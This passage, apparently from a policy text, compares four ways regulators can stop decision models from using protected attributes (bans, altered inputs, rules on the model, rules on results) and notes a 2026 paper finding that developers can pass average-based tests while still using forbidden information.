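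Yang, Xiao and Mazaheri (2026) show in *Masking Causality and Conditional Dependence* that a developer can pass a test based on averages across its decisions while using forbidden information. They argue that regulators should regulate the decision rule itself.

### The four instruments side by side

| Instrument | What the regulator must know | What it must be able to check | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
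| Plain ban | Which attribute to exclude | The model's list of inputs | Proxies take the attribute's place, or the model misjudges a group and nobody has the data to notice |
| Altered inputs | How the inputs relate to the outcome in each group and, when adding noise, how the developer weighs the groups' errors | That the developer can't get the original data or the attribute elsewhere | Outside data undo the alteration, wrong guesses about people's groups misplace the noise, and courts may see disparate treatment |
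| Rules on the model | Which outcome the model should predict, and how the developer's aims differ from the regulator's | The training data and the model, or a summary aimed at the likely conflict | The summary misses the part that matters, or everyone accepts the wrong outcome as the target |
| Rules on results | How large a gap is acceptable, and how much accuracy the business needs | Decisions and outcomes for each group, preferably on fresh data | Changes among applicants look like discrimination, alternatives work only on past data, and averages hide forbidden uses |
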